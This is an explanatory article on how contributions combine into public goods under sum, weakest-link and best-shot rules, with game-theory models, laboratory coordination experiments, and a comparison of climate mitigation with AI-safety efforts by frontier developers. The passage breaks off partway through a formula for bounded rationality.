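# Aggregate-effort and weakest-link public goods: climate mitigation and AI safety compared

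## How separate efforts combine into a public good

In economics, a public good is a benefit that nobody can exclude others from and that one person's use does not diminish. A stable climate is an example, and so is the absence of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Both depend on the separate efforts of many governments and companies, but public goods differ in how those efforts combine. For some, everyone receives the sum of all contributions. For others, the smallest or the largest contribution determines the amount everyone receives. Economists call the rule that turns contributions into this amount the aggregation rule, the "aggregation technology" or the "social composition function". The rule affects who has a reason to contribute, and so what a treaty would have to achieve.

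### Free riding and two small games

A street lamp on a lane of ten houses is a small public good. It lights the lane for all ten households even if only one paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less light for others. A household that enjoys the light but leaves others to pay for it is free riding. Within a country, the government can tax all ten households and buy the lamp itself. No such authority exists between countries, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), so international agreements have to be self-enforcing. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

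When each person's result depends on what others do, economists predict behavior by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is one, because a lone driver on the right would crash. Everyone driving on the right is another. A situation can therefore have several equilibria, and some may be worse for everybody than others.

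Suppose two neighbours share an icy drive. A bag of salt costs 3, and each bag spread makes the drive safer by an amount worth 2 to each of them. If both buy a bag, each spends 3 and gets 4, for a net gain of 1. If only one buys, the buyer loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each neighbour does better by 1 by not buying, whatever the other does. So neither buys, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though all prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

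Suppose the same neighbours want to carry a wardrobe upstairs, a job that takes two. Each loses 1 in effort by turning up and gains 2 if the wardrobe gets upstairs. If both turn up, each is 1 ahead, while someone who turns up alone loses 1. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if sure that the others will. It has a good equilibrium, where both help, and a bad one, where both stay at home. In a third equilibrium, each turns up with a probability of one half. This probability is the tipping point, because turning up is worthwhile when the other is more likely than not to come.

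### The sum, the minimum and the maximum

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. In a 1983 article in the journal *Public Choice*, Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described two alternatives. In a weakest-link good, the amount equals the smallest contribution, and in a best-shot good, it equals the largest.

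Jack Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant owns a piece of the coast and decides how high a sea wall to build there. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on a blog about behavioural economics, retells the story with four landowners. If Carl builds a low wall, Andy's high wall doesn't protect him, because water that enters over Carl's land floods the whole island. Research is the usual example of a best shot, because the most successful team makes the breakthrough for everyone and the other teams' work adds nothing to it.

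Each of n contributors puts in an amount, g₁ to gₙ, and everyone receives an amount G of the good. If three contributors put in 2, 5 and 9, the rules give very different values of G.

| Rule | Formula | G for 2, 5 and 9 | G if the 2 rises to 3 | G if the 9 rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
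| Best shot | G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

If the public good is the sum of contributions, it makes no difference who supplies the extra unit, but if it is the minimum, only the lowest contributor can increase it. The ten units, out of sixteen, that the others have built above 2 are then wasted. This also changes the temptation to free ride, because a neighbour's high wall cannot make up for a low one. With two islanders, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, Anarchia becomes the wardrobe game. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces exactly those payoffs from a 1998 textbook that Hirshleifer co-wrote.

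Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, attacks the island example because its formula leaves out an owner's option to wall in all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two owners split a square island down the middle, each has a sea front two side-lengths long and needs three side-lengths of wall to enclose his half. An owner who builds all three stays dry even if the neighbour builds nothing, so the two can have different levels of protection, and the lower level no longer determines both. The arrangement is wasteful because the first owner builds three lengths and the second, who can use the dividing wall, builds two, making five in total, while a joint wall around the island would need only four.

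The objection seems right, and any supposed weakest-link good can be checked by asking whether a careful participant can protect itself separately. In some of the other standard examples, it can't. A fast ship in a convoy gains nothing from its speed as long as the convoy has to stay together, and a strong worker in a line of people passing bricks can move no more than the slowest worker. Geography can also weaken the rule. *Flooding and the weak link game* describes a valley whose landowners are supposed to clear debris from a stream. One blockage floods everybody upstream but leaves the people below dry, so a single failure does great harm without harming everyone equally.

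### Weaker links and better shots

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, judge pure minima and maxima to be rare among the problems that countries face together. They work instead with two milder classes, which they trace to earlier writing by Richard Cornes and by Sandler. In a weaker-link good, low contributions count most but higher ones still add something. Anarchia's flood protection becomes one if the ground is uneven, because a higher wall on one property then still keeps some water out. Their other examples include pest control and protection against computer viruses on a shared network. In a better-shot good, the largest contribution counts most but smaller ones still help. For example, the world gained something from having both Salk's and Sabin's polio vaccines.

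Arce and Sandler make the distinction precise by asking where an extra unit of effort does the most good. In their weaker-link example with two countries, each country receives a benefit of 4, before costs, when both contribute one unit, but only 3 when one contributes two units and the other none. The same total effort therefore produces more when it is spread evenly. In their better-shot example, concentrating the effort produces more, with a benefit of 7 when one country contributes both units and 6 when each contributes one.

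*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a published correction to Hirshleifer's original article, gives a single formula that can cover many of these cases. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The result is the sum of the contributions if every weight is 1, and the smallest contribution if that one has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Weights that fall as contributions get larger give the cases in between. For example, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 yield 2 + 2.5 + 2.25, or 6.75.

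Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a smoother formula that runs all the way from the minimum to the maximum:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula combines contributions by raising each one to the power ρ, multiplying it by that contributor's weight β, adding the results, and raising the total to the power 1/ρ. The parameter ρ measures how well one person's contribution can substitute for another's. When ρ and every weight are 1, the formula gives the sum of the contributions, which is 16 in the running example. Weights of one third make comparison easier because they keep every result between the smallest contribution and the largest. With these weights, the result at ρ = 1 is the average.

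| ρ | Kind of good | G for 2, 5 and 9, with weights of ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | Weakest link | 2 |
| −10 | Weaker link | 2.23 |
| −1 | Weaker link | 3.70 |
| 1 | Aggregate effort | 5.33 |
| 2 | Better shot | 6.06 |
| 10 | Better shot | 8.07 |
| towards +∞ | Best shot | 9 |

The difference is clearer in the effect of a small extra effort than in the totals. At ρ = −1, a small increase from the person who gives 2 adds about twenty times as much as the same increase from the person who gives 9. At ρ = 1 the two increases add the same amount, and at ρ = 2 the increase from the person who gives 9 adds four and a half times as much.

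"Weaker link" is thus a broad label, and applying it to a problem explains little without some idea of the value of ρ. When ρ is just under 1, the good behaves almost like a sum, and a contributor who gives nothing does limited damage. When ρ is below zero, a single contribution of nothing reduces the whole good to nothing, however much the others give.

### International problems, and restraint as a contribution

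Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied this approach to problems between states, which he sorted into five classes. A single best effort needs only one capable country. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids would protect everyone, whoever built it. A weakest-link effort needs every country, as in polio eradication, because the virus can spread again from any place where it survives. Aggregate efforts, such as climate change mitigation, depend on what all states do together. Mutual restraint covers agreements about what states should not do, such as a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning. Coordination covers cases where states mainly need to do the same thing, such as adopting an international standard for time.

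In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) arranges single best efforts, aggregate efforts and weakest links along a spectrum according to how many countries have to cooperate, with aggregate efforts in the middle. Climate mitigation can go ahead without Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little greenhouse gas to make much difference, but polio eradication needs even small countries to cooperate.

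Mutual restraint describes what states contribute, not how their contributions combine, so it has no place of its own on that spectrum. Arce and Sandler, for example, list the fiscal and monetary discipline of countries that share a currency among their weaker-link goods. Each government contributes by holding back from borrowing or printing money.

When restraint is the contribution, the minimum rule has a second description. Quiet in a dormitory at night is a public good, and each sleeper contributes by keeping the noise down. Roughly speaking, the loudest person decides how quiet the room is. Let noise run from 0 to 10 and measure restraint as the distance below 10. Three people who make noise at levels 8, 5 and 1 then show restraint of 2, 5 and 9. The smallest restraint (2) and the greatest noise (8) belong to the same person, and either number fixes the other. In general, if aᵢ is how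 far person i goes and M is the furthest anyone could go, then

min(M − aᵢ) = M − max(aᵢ)

A weakest-link good that consists of restraint is therefore equivalent to a danger set by whoever is most reckless. The maximum on the right-hand side is the largest harmful act, not the largest protective one, so it does not make this a best-shot good. The sum can also be restated in terms of harm. Total restraint in the dormitory is 16, the 30 units of noise that three people could have made minus the 14 they did make.

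Climate mitigation is usually classified as an aggregate-effort public good because the climate responds to total emissions, so a tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting counts the same as a tonne avoided by any other. Preventing an AI catastrophe is often classified as a weakest-link good. If one reckless frontier developer (a company or state project building the most capable AI systems of the day) is enough to cause a disaster that reaches everyone, then the world is only as safe as the least careful of these developers, and the care that the others take cannot make up the difference. This conclusion depends on whether one developer really would be enough and whether the others have any way to protect themselves.

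## Who contributes, and how much, under each rule

The aggregation rule also affects how much each contributor has reason to give. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian (2004) models this for a computer system whose programmers and administrators each decide how much effort to spend on keeping it running. He treats reliability as a public good because everyone who depends on the system benefits when it works. The mathematics isn't specific to computers, so the model also fits other groups whose separate efforts make a shared disaster less likely.

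### Payoffs and preferred efforts

Each participant, or agent, chooses an effort x at a cost of c per unit. The aggregation rule combines all the efforts into a single number F, and the system then works with probability P(F). More effort raises this probability, but each further unit raises it by less than the unit before. An agent who values a working system at v expects a payoff of

P(F) × v − c × x

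Agents who decide separately weigh the cost of their effort against their own benefit and ignore the benefit to everyone else. The social optimum is the set of efforts that maximizes the sum of all agents' payoffs.

Suppose the system works with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so each extra unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. An agent working alone adds effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost. This happens when v × e^(−x) = c, where x is the agent's effort, v is the value it places on a working system, and c is the cost per unit of effort. The agent therefore contributes ln(v/c), which leaves a c/v chance of failure. If v = 10 and c = 1, the agent contributes 2.3 units and the system works 90% of the time.

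This is the agent's preferred effort. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost, so an agent with a value of 20 and a unit cost of 2 would also choose 2.3.

### One provider under the sum

Suppose five agents each have a value of 10 and a unit cost of 1. Under the sum rule, each agent's best reply is to add whatever the others' total lacks to reach 2.3 units, or nothing if they have already reached it. In equilibrium the five contribute 2.3 units in total, so the system works 90% of the time, the same as with a single agent. One agent may contribute the full amount, or all five may share it.

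At the social optimum, total effort F satisfies 50 × e^(−F) = 1, because each unit benefits five agents who each value success at 10. Total effort is then 3.9 units and reliability is 98%. Free riding therefore leaves a 10% chance of failure, compared with 2% at the optimum. With ten identical agents, equilibrium reliability would still be 90%, but optimal reliability would rise to 99%, so underprovision gets worse as the group grows.

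If the agents differ, the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio provides everything. This agent wants a higher total than the others do, and once the total exceeds what they want, they have no reason to add anything. The provider may not be the agent with the lowest unit cost. Suppose Ann has a value of 10 and a unit cost of 1, while Ben has a value of 3 and a unit cost of ½. Ann's ratio is 10 and Ben's is 6, so Ann provides everything, although Ben could do it at half the cost.

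The extreme prediction that only one agent contributes comes from assuming that each unit of effort is equally burdensome, however much the agent has already given. Cornes and Hartley use a model in which players divide an income between private spending and the public good, so each further contribution is a greater sacrifice because less is left for private spending. Players with the same income and tastes then all contribute, but they free ride by giving too little. For example, if five players each have an income of 12 and each player's satisfaction equals private spending multiplied by the public good, each gives 2 in equilibrium, although all would be better off if each gave 6.

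### The best shot, and who gets stuck with it

Under the maximum rule, only the largest contribution counts, so there is no point in two agents working. Varian concludes that the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work, as under the sum rule, with the same shortfall from the optimum.

Cornes and Hartley show that a best-shot good can have several equilibria, each with a different sole provider. The provider may therefore be an agent who values success less than another does. Suppose an agent who values success at 4 is already putting in its preferred effort of 1.4, which makes the system work 75% of the time. A second agent values success at 10, and both have a unit cost of 1. If reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the second agent would add 0.9 units and raise it to 90%. If reliability depends only on the larger effort, 0.9 units from the second agent would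 achieve nothing. It would have to put in the full 2.3 units to reach 90%, for a net payoff of 6.7, but it gets 7.5 by doing nothing. The first agent therefore remains the sole provider, and reliability stays at 75%.

This fits the conclusion of Hirshleifer's 1983 article that a best-shot rule aggravates underprovision compared with the sum.

### The least willing agent under the minimum

Under the minimum rule, each agent's best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others, up to its own preferred effort. Any effort above that level is wasted because it doesn't raise the minimum. An agent that does less saves some effort, but it loses more than it saves because nobody else can make up the shortfall.

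If all five agents value success at 10, there is an equilibrium in which each puts in 2.3 units and the system works 90% of the time. This is also the social optimum. Raising the minimum, x, by one unit takes one unit of effort from each agent, or five in total, and all five benefit. More effort is worthwhile until 50 × e^(−x) = 5, which simplifies to 10 × e^(−x) = 1, the condition a single agent applies. The number of agents cancels out, so any number of identical agents has an equilibrium at the social optimum.

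People can still be worse off with a weakest-link good. The five agents spend a total of 11.5 units of effort to reach 90%, while under the sum 3.9 units would be enough for 98%. After subtracting effort, their combined payoff is 33.5 under the minimum and 42.7 under the sum, even with free riding under the sum. The minimum rule removes the gap between what agents do and what they should do partly because reliability takes so much more effort that they should aim lower.

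Suppose the fifth agent cares less than the others, and its value falls from 10 to 2. Its preferred effort then falls to 0.7, and the other four have no reason to contribute more than that.

| Values of the five agents | Sum: equilibrium | Sum: optimum | Minimum: best equilibrium | Minimum: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 90% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 90% | 98% | 50% | 88% |

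Under the sum, the fifth agent's loss of interest doesn't change the equilibrium, because one of the others would provide the good anyway. Under the minimum, reliability drops to 50%, although 88% would still be best for the group. Even if the other four valued success at 1,000 each, reliability would still be only 50% under the minimum, compared with 99.9% under the sum. If the fifth agent valued success at 1 or less, its preferred effort would be zero, and under the minimum the system would never work.

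The fifth agent is acting rationally when it stops short of the optimum, where it would have to put in 2.1 units for something worth at most 2 to it. Its payoff would fall by 0.7, while each of the other four would gain 2.4. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction makes the same point with a diagram of two people. Beyond the effort that the less willing person prefers, one can gain only at the other's expense, and the efficient amount lies somewhere in that range. The four could afford to pay the fifth to do more, or a court could make it liable for falling short, a remedy that Varian also analyses.

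### What happens as the group grows

Varian also considers a group whose members value success equally but have different costs of effort. The member with the lowest cost determines reliability under the sum, and the member with the highest cost determines it under the minimum. A larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually low cost and someone with an unusually high one, so adding members tends to make a system more reliable under the sum and less reliable under the minimum.

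To see how large the effect can be, suppose every agent values success at 10 and unit costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The values below show reliability averaged over many such groups.

| Number of agents | Sum: equilibrium | Sum: optimum | Minimum: best equilibrium | Minimum: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 98.9% | 10% | 50% |
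| 19 | 95% | 99.7% | 5% | 50% |

Under the weakest-link rule, the optimal reliability stays at 50% as the group grows, because it depends on the average cost, which is about the same in large and small groups. The equilibrium reliability falls because it depends on the highest cost, which rises with group size. With 19 agents, the group achieves a tenth of the optimal reliability.

These figures assume that costs differ greatly between agents. If costs ranged only from 0.9 to 1.1, reliability under the minimum rule could never fall below 89%, however many agents joined. Adding agents lowers reliability only by making it more likely that one of them is very reluctant, so in a real weakest-link problem it is most important to know how reluctant the worst plausible participant would be.

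### Many equilibria, down to zero

Under the minimum rule, a Nash equilibrium need not be at the highest effort the least willing agent would accept, although the agents have always settled there so far. Suppose the five identical agents each put in 1 unit, so that the system works only 63% of the time. An agent who did more would waste the extra effort, and one who did less would lower everyone's reliability, including its own, so no agent gains by changing its effort alone. The same is true if everyone puts in ½ a unit, or nothing at all. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, every equal effort from zero up to the lowest preferred effort is an equilibrium.

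All the agents prefer the higher equilibria to the lower ones, so Varian finds it natural to expect the highest. But an agent who contributes a lot needs to be confident that everyone else will too. In the earlier two-person wardrobe game, turning up was worthwhile if the other person was at least 50% likely to come. If the job needed five people, with the same cost and benefit, each of the other four would have to be about 84% likely to come, because the chance of all four coming would then be 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

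*An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) describes a way of predicting which equilibrium people will reach. In its game, a player's payoff is the lowest effort in the group minus c times the player's own effort. If two players choose between efforts of 1 and 2, a player who alone goes up to 2 loses c, and a player who alone drops to 1 loses 1 − c. When c is more than ½, going up alone loses more, so low effort is the safer equilibrium, which game theorists call risk-dominant.

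For larger groups, Goeree and Holt compare equilibria using a single function, called a potential. When one player changes effort, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The potential is greatest at the highest-effort equilibrium if the number of players times c is less than 1, and at the lowest-effort equilibrium if it is more than 1. With c at ¼, this test favors the highest effort in a group of three and the lowest in a group of five, although both groups have the same set of equilibria.

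The same calculation for Varian's five identical agents gives an effort of 0.7 each and a reliability of 50%, well below the 90% in the best equilibrium. For ten agents it gives zero effort. The number of identical agents doesn't matter if they can count on reaching the best equilibrium, but it may matter a great deal otherwise. This is still a hypothesis about how people handle risk, which only experiments can test.

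Cornes and Hartley reach a similarly discouraging answer another way. They start with a weaker-link good, which has just one equilibrium in which people contribute, and bring it closer to a pure minimum by lowering the parameter ρ in the CES formula. In the example of five players with an income of 12, each still gives 2 as ρ falls, the same as under the sum. The exact minimum has many equilibria, including the best outcome, in which each player gives 6.

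If one of five equal contributors gives 1% less, the good falls by only about 0.2%, and that contributor keeps the whole saving. The others have the same reason to cut back, so contributions fall. When ρ is extremely low, the gain from each such cut is so small that real people might not bother. Still, the example shows that results for an exact minimum may not hold for goods that merely resemble one.

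### Moving one after another

The problem of confidence disappears if the agents move in turn and each can see the earlier efforts. The last of the five identical agents will match the lowest effort so far, up to 2.3. Knowing this, the fourth can safely put in 2.3 if the first three have, and so on back to the first agent. Low effort is no longer an equilibrium, because the first agent can bring about a better result by putting in 2.3. Varian shows that the only equilibrium is now the best one from the simultaneous game. Hirshleifer had used the same reasoning to argue that the best equilibrium was the one to expect.

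Acting in sequence doesn't help when an agent is reluctant to contribute. If one of the five values success at 2, the others know that it will stop at an effort of 0.7 wherever it comes in the order, so reliability is again 50%. The argument for acting in sequence also assumes that agents can observe each other's efforts and can't withdraw their own later. Both assumptions hold fairly well for a sea wall, but care taken inside a company is harder for outsiders to see and easier to abandon.

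Under the sum rule, agents may provide less in total when they contribute in turn than when they contribute at the same time. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) shows that an agent who moves first can commit to giving little and leave the rest to those who come later. Take again two agents with values of 10 and 4. If they choose at the same time, the agent with the higher value provides 2.3 units and reliability is 90%. If that agent moves first, it can provide nothing, knowing that the other will then provide 1.4 units. Reliability drops to 75%, but the first mover's payoff rises from 6.7 to 7.5. The first mover gains from this only when the two agents' values are fairly close. With values of 10 and 2, free riding would give it a payoff of 5, less than the 6.7 it gets by providing the good itself, so it contributes.

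The order of moves also matters. If the agent who cares less goes first, it contributes nothing, the other provides all the effort, and reliability returns to 90%. Varian also finds that if the two agents could bid for the right to go first, the one who cares less would bid more, because it would free-ride on a larger contribution.

When one agent acts early under the weakest-link rule, the others can be more confident that their own effort will count. But early action gives them a reason to do less under the aggregate-effort rule, and an agent who foresees this may prefer to be the first to hold back.

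### The case for optimism, and its limits

Hirshleifer concluded in 1983 that underprovision tends to be considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, likewise predict from theory that free riding will be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. On this view, the weakest-link rule is favorable because it gives people little incentive to leave the work to others.

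Hirshleifer used the weakest-link idea to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, the situation is close to a weakest link, so doing one's share is in one's own interest. The explanation is attractive, but people may also help because their neighbours' suffering moves them, and we can't separate the two motives from the historical pattern alone.

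The optimism depends on the agents being similar. Brooks, who is otherwise critical of the theory, accepts that voluntary contributions could well reach the efficient amount "in a world of equals". *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* argues that forming a coalition is of interest only when the players differ. Identical players may still need help choosing the best equilibrium, but they have no conflict for a treaty to settle. One reluctant agent can be enough to change this, as the example shows.

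Agents may have the same costs without knowing it, and this can reduce their effort. Suppose two agents value success at 10, and each has a unit cost that is equally likely to be 1 or 5. An agent with a cost of 5 puts in 0.7. If both costs are 1 and both agents know this, they can each put in 2.3 and reach 90% reliability. If each knows only its own cost, an agent with a cost of 1 faces a 50% chance that any effort above 0.7 will achieve nothing, so it puts in no more than 1.6, and reliability is at most 80%. With five such agents, the chance that the other four all have low costs is only one in sixteen, so no agent puts in more than 0.7. Reliability is then 50% even when all five have low costs.

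In a preliminary draft, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) show more generally that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when costs are private. In their model, if agents can announce their exact costs beforehand, honesty is an equilibrium and the result is as good as if everyone had known the costs from the start. If they can say only whether conditions are favorable, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Their published paper, *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (2019), likewise finds that communication may be useless if the messages are too crude. It also finds that making agents more similar can sometimes lower their payoffs when costs are private.

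The optimistic reading also depends on nobody gaining by contributing less than the others. In Varian's model, an agent who cuts back saves effort but gains nothing else. A company that spends less time on safety than its rivals may also reach the market before them. If that advantage is large enough, the company gains by doing less than the others even though it makes itself less safe, and equal effort is no longer an equilibrium.

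## Laboratory experiments on the three rules

Under the minimum rule, theory allows almost any result, from everyone giving the best amount to everyone giving nothing. To find out which equilibrium people reach, economists have volunteers play these games for money. The volunteers have usually been students, in groups of two to sixteen.

### Pairs under all three rules

In 1989, Harrison and Hirshleifer noted that people free ride far less than the usual theory predicts, possibly because many public goods don't follow the sum rule that the theory assumes. They had pairs of subjects play under the sum, minimum and maximum rules. In a sequential version, the second player saw the first player's contribution before choosing. In a simultaneous version, both players chose without seeing what the other gave.

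Subjects' behavior strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules when they moved in turn, but they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal when they chose at the same time.

The difference fits the earlier argument that moving in turn removes the problem of confidence under the minimum rule. The sequential results are therefore good evidence that people respond to the incentives each rule creates. But they provide little evidence about whether people trust one another enough to reach the best equilibrium when they must choose without knowing what the others chose, and in a pair each person has to rely on only one other.

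### Large groups fall to the lowest effort

The best-known test of that kind of trust is the minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Crawford (1991) gives a detailed account in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every subject chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and then learned the lowest effort in the group. Each subject earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort.

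| Own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if all subjects choose it, and they all earn the most when everyone chooses 7. Nobody can gain by free riding, because a subject who chooses less effort than the others loses 20 cents for every 10 cents saved.

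Even so, the large groups failed. Their efforts varied widely in the first round and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the subjects had reached an effort of 1, which was by then the most common choice in every group.

Fear of a single low contributor is enough to explain this. Suppose a subject thinks that each other player has a 90% chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. With one partner, choosing 7 earns $1.18 on average, while choosing 1 earns a certain 70 cents. With 14 others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is only 23%, so choosing 7 earns 37 cents on average. Choosing 1 is now better, even though the subject is just as confident in each player. As with the wardrobe, the confidence needed in each person rises with group size, here from 50% in a pair to about 95% in a group of 15.

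The fear then comes true, because in a large group with varied first choices, somebody will probably choose a low number. Everyone who chose a higher number sees that the extra effort was wasted and has a reason to choose a lower one next time. A subject who expects the others to do this has a reason to go lower still.

Another part of the experiment rules out the explanation that subjects didn't understand which outcome was best. Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free for several rounds, so choosing 7 could never lose money. In the first of these rounds, 84% of subjects chose 7, and by the fifth, 96% did. The experimenters then restored the cost of 10 cents per unit. Within five rounds, 84% of subjects were choosing the lowest effort, although they had just seen almost everyone choose the highest.

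Even if each of 15 people independently has a 96% chance of choosing 7, all 15 will do so only about 54% of the time.

Some of the same subjects then played in pairs, with the original costs. Most pairs that stayed together settled on the highest effort, even though these subjects had just seen effort collapse in the large group. A partner is easier to trust than 14 strangers, but Crawford notes that subjects in fixed pairs, unlike those in the other treatments, seem to have chosen partly to influence later rounds. A subject who chooses 7 while the partner chooses 1 gives up 60 cents in that round and recovers it in one round in which both choose 7. In a large group, one person who sets an example can't raise the minimum. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of lower risk from that of greater influence over others.

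The potential test that Goeree and Holt use fits these results fairly well. Effort costs half as much as the benefit of raising the minimum, so the number of players times this ratio is exactly 1 for a pair, and the test favors no equilibrium. For 15 players the product is 7.5, which clearly favors the lowest effort. When effort is free, the product is zero and the test favors the highest effort.

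### An uncertain threshold

In many real problems, nobody knows how much effort will be enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared the sum and minimum rules under this uncertainty, in an experiment with 580 university students in Vienna in groups of ten.

Each student had 20 tokens. The first ten cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the rest cost 50 cents each. Under every rule, each contributed token paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, each member lost €15. The sum rule required the group's total to reach the threshold, while the weakest-link rule required every member to reach it.

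The threshold was either known (15 tokens per person, or 150 in total), drawn from a narrow range (14 to 16, or 140 to 160), or drawn from a wide one (10 to 20, or 100 to 200). The students first made one decision without communicating, and the experimenters told them nothing about the result. They then joined new groups, in which each member proposed a group total and pledged a contribution. Nothing bound them to keep their pledges. These are the average chances of reaching the threshold after the pledges:

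| Threshold | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did better than the sum groups. Each student knew to give at least 15 tokens and could not hope that others would make up for a smaller contribution. Of the hundred students in this treatment, 99 gave at least 15 tokens. Under the sum rule, 14% gave less than that, and 3% gave nothing.

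In theory, a threshold in the wide range should hurt the sum groups more. Under the sum rule, one more token raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the giver. With the 5-cent return, the giver gains 20 cents from a token that costs 50 cents, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, a token from the lowest contributor raises the chance by 9 percentage points, which is worth €1.36, so every equal contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is an equilibrium.

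The results went the other way. When the threshold became uncertain, average contributions hardly changed under either rule, but individual contributions varied more. Under the sum rule, the 25% of students who gave all their tokens partly made up for the 32% who gave fewer than 15. Under the weakest-link rule, only 17% gave fewer than 15 and only 5% gave nothing, but no one could make up for them. Four of the ten groups were certain to fail because at least one member had given less than 10, the lowest possible threshold.

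The drop from 90% to 15% is partly due to the wide threshold range itself. If all ten members still gave 15, they would meet a threshold drawn from that range only 55% of the time. The rest of the drop, from 55% to 15%, comes from the low contributors.

The pledges helped a great deal. Without them, 30% of groups reached a known threshold under either rule. Under the wide range, the chances of reaching the threshold without pledges were 2% for the weakest link and 37% for the sum. Students found it easiest to know what to promise when the threshold was known and the weakest-link rule applied, and in that case 77% gave exactly what they had pledged. The round with pledges always came second, so practice could account for part of the improvement, although the students had received no feedback to learn from.

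With about ten groups in each treatment, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. The finding that uncertainty does little harm under the sum rule is less secure than the weakest-link finding, because Barrett and Dannenberg found severe harm in similar experiments on climate thresholds. Carlsson and colleagues note that their own students kept their pledges better, but can't say for certain why. The damage under the weakest-link rule is much larger, and was obviously caused by the few people who gave little.

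Groups of ten could reach 90%, while the groups of 14 to 16 in Texas collapsed. Besides the pledges, one difference was that the groups of ten had more favorable payoffs. A student who gave 15 tokens spent €2.75, after counting their own return, to help avoid a loss of €15. That is worthwhile if there is at least an 18% chance that the other nine will do their part, whereas choosing 7 over 1 in the Texas game requires a 50% chance. The students in Vienna also had no earlier round in which to see someone else fail to do their part. The trust a weakest-link good requires therefore depends on both the number of people and the size of the loss from wasted effort relative to the gain from success.

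### An institution that can't punish anyone

A group might solve this trust problem by agreeing on a common effort before anyone contributes. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested whether people would form an institution to do this. At the University of Innsbruck, 272 subjects played in fixed groups of eight. About half of them played 20 rounds with the payoffs from the Texas game, and some of those groups could form an institution from round 11.

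It worked in three steps:

1. Each subject decided whether to join.
2. The experimenters announced how many had joined, and the institution went ahead only if every one of them confirmed.
3. Each member proposed a number from 1 to 7, and the lowest proposal became the effort of all members. Outsiders chose their own numbers at the same time.

Earnings still depended on the lowest effort in the whole group, including outsiders. The institution couldn't fine anybody or make a member do more than they had proposed.

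If all eight join, this removes the risk of wasted effort completely. A member who proposes 7 when another proposes 3 pays only for an effort of 3, so a high proposal can't be wasted, and a lower one can only hold everyone back. Nash equilibrium alone still permits many outcomes, but once theorists allow for small mistakes, several standard methods for choosing among equilibria select the same one, in which everyone joins, confirms and proposes 7.

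In all nine groups with the Texas payoffs, some members tried to form an institution in each of the ten rounds, and 80 of these 90 attempts succeeded. The group's lowest effort stopped falling and averaged 4.43 over those rounds, compared with 1.48 in groups that had no such option. But only 41 of the 80 institutions included all eight people, and full institutions became less common as the rounds went on. Even when everyone had joined, the lowest effort averaged 5.63 instead of 7.

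That last number is hard to explain by mistrust, because a member of a full institution has nothing to fear. Caparrós and colleagues explain it by bounded rationality, using a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option j is

P(j) = e^(λVⱼ) / (e^(λV₁) + e^(λV₂) + … + e^(λV₇))

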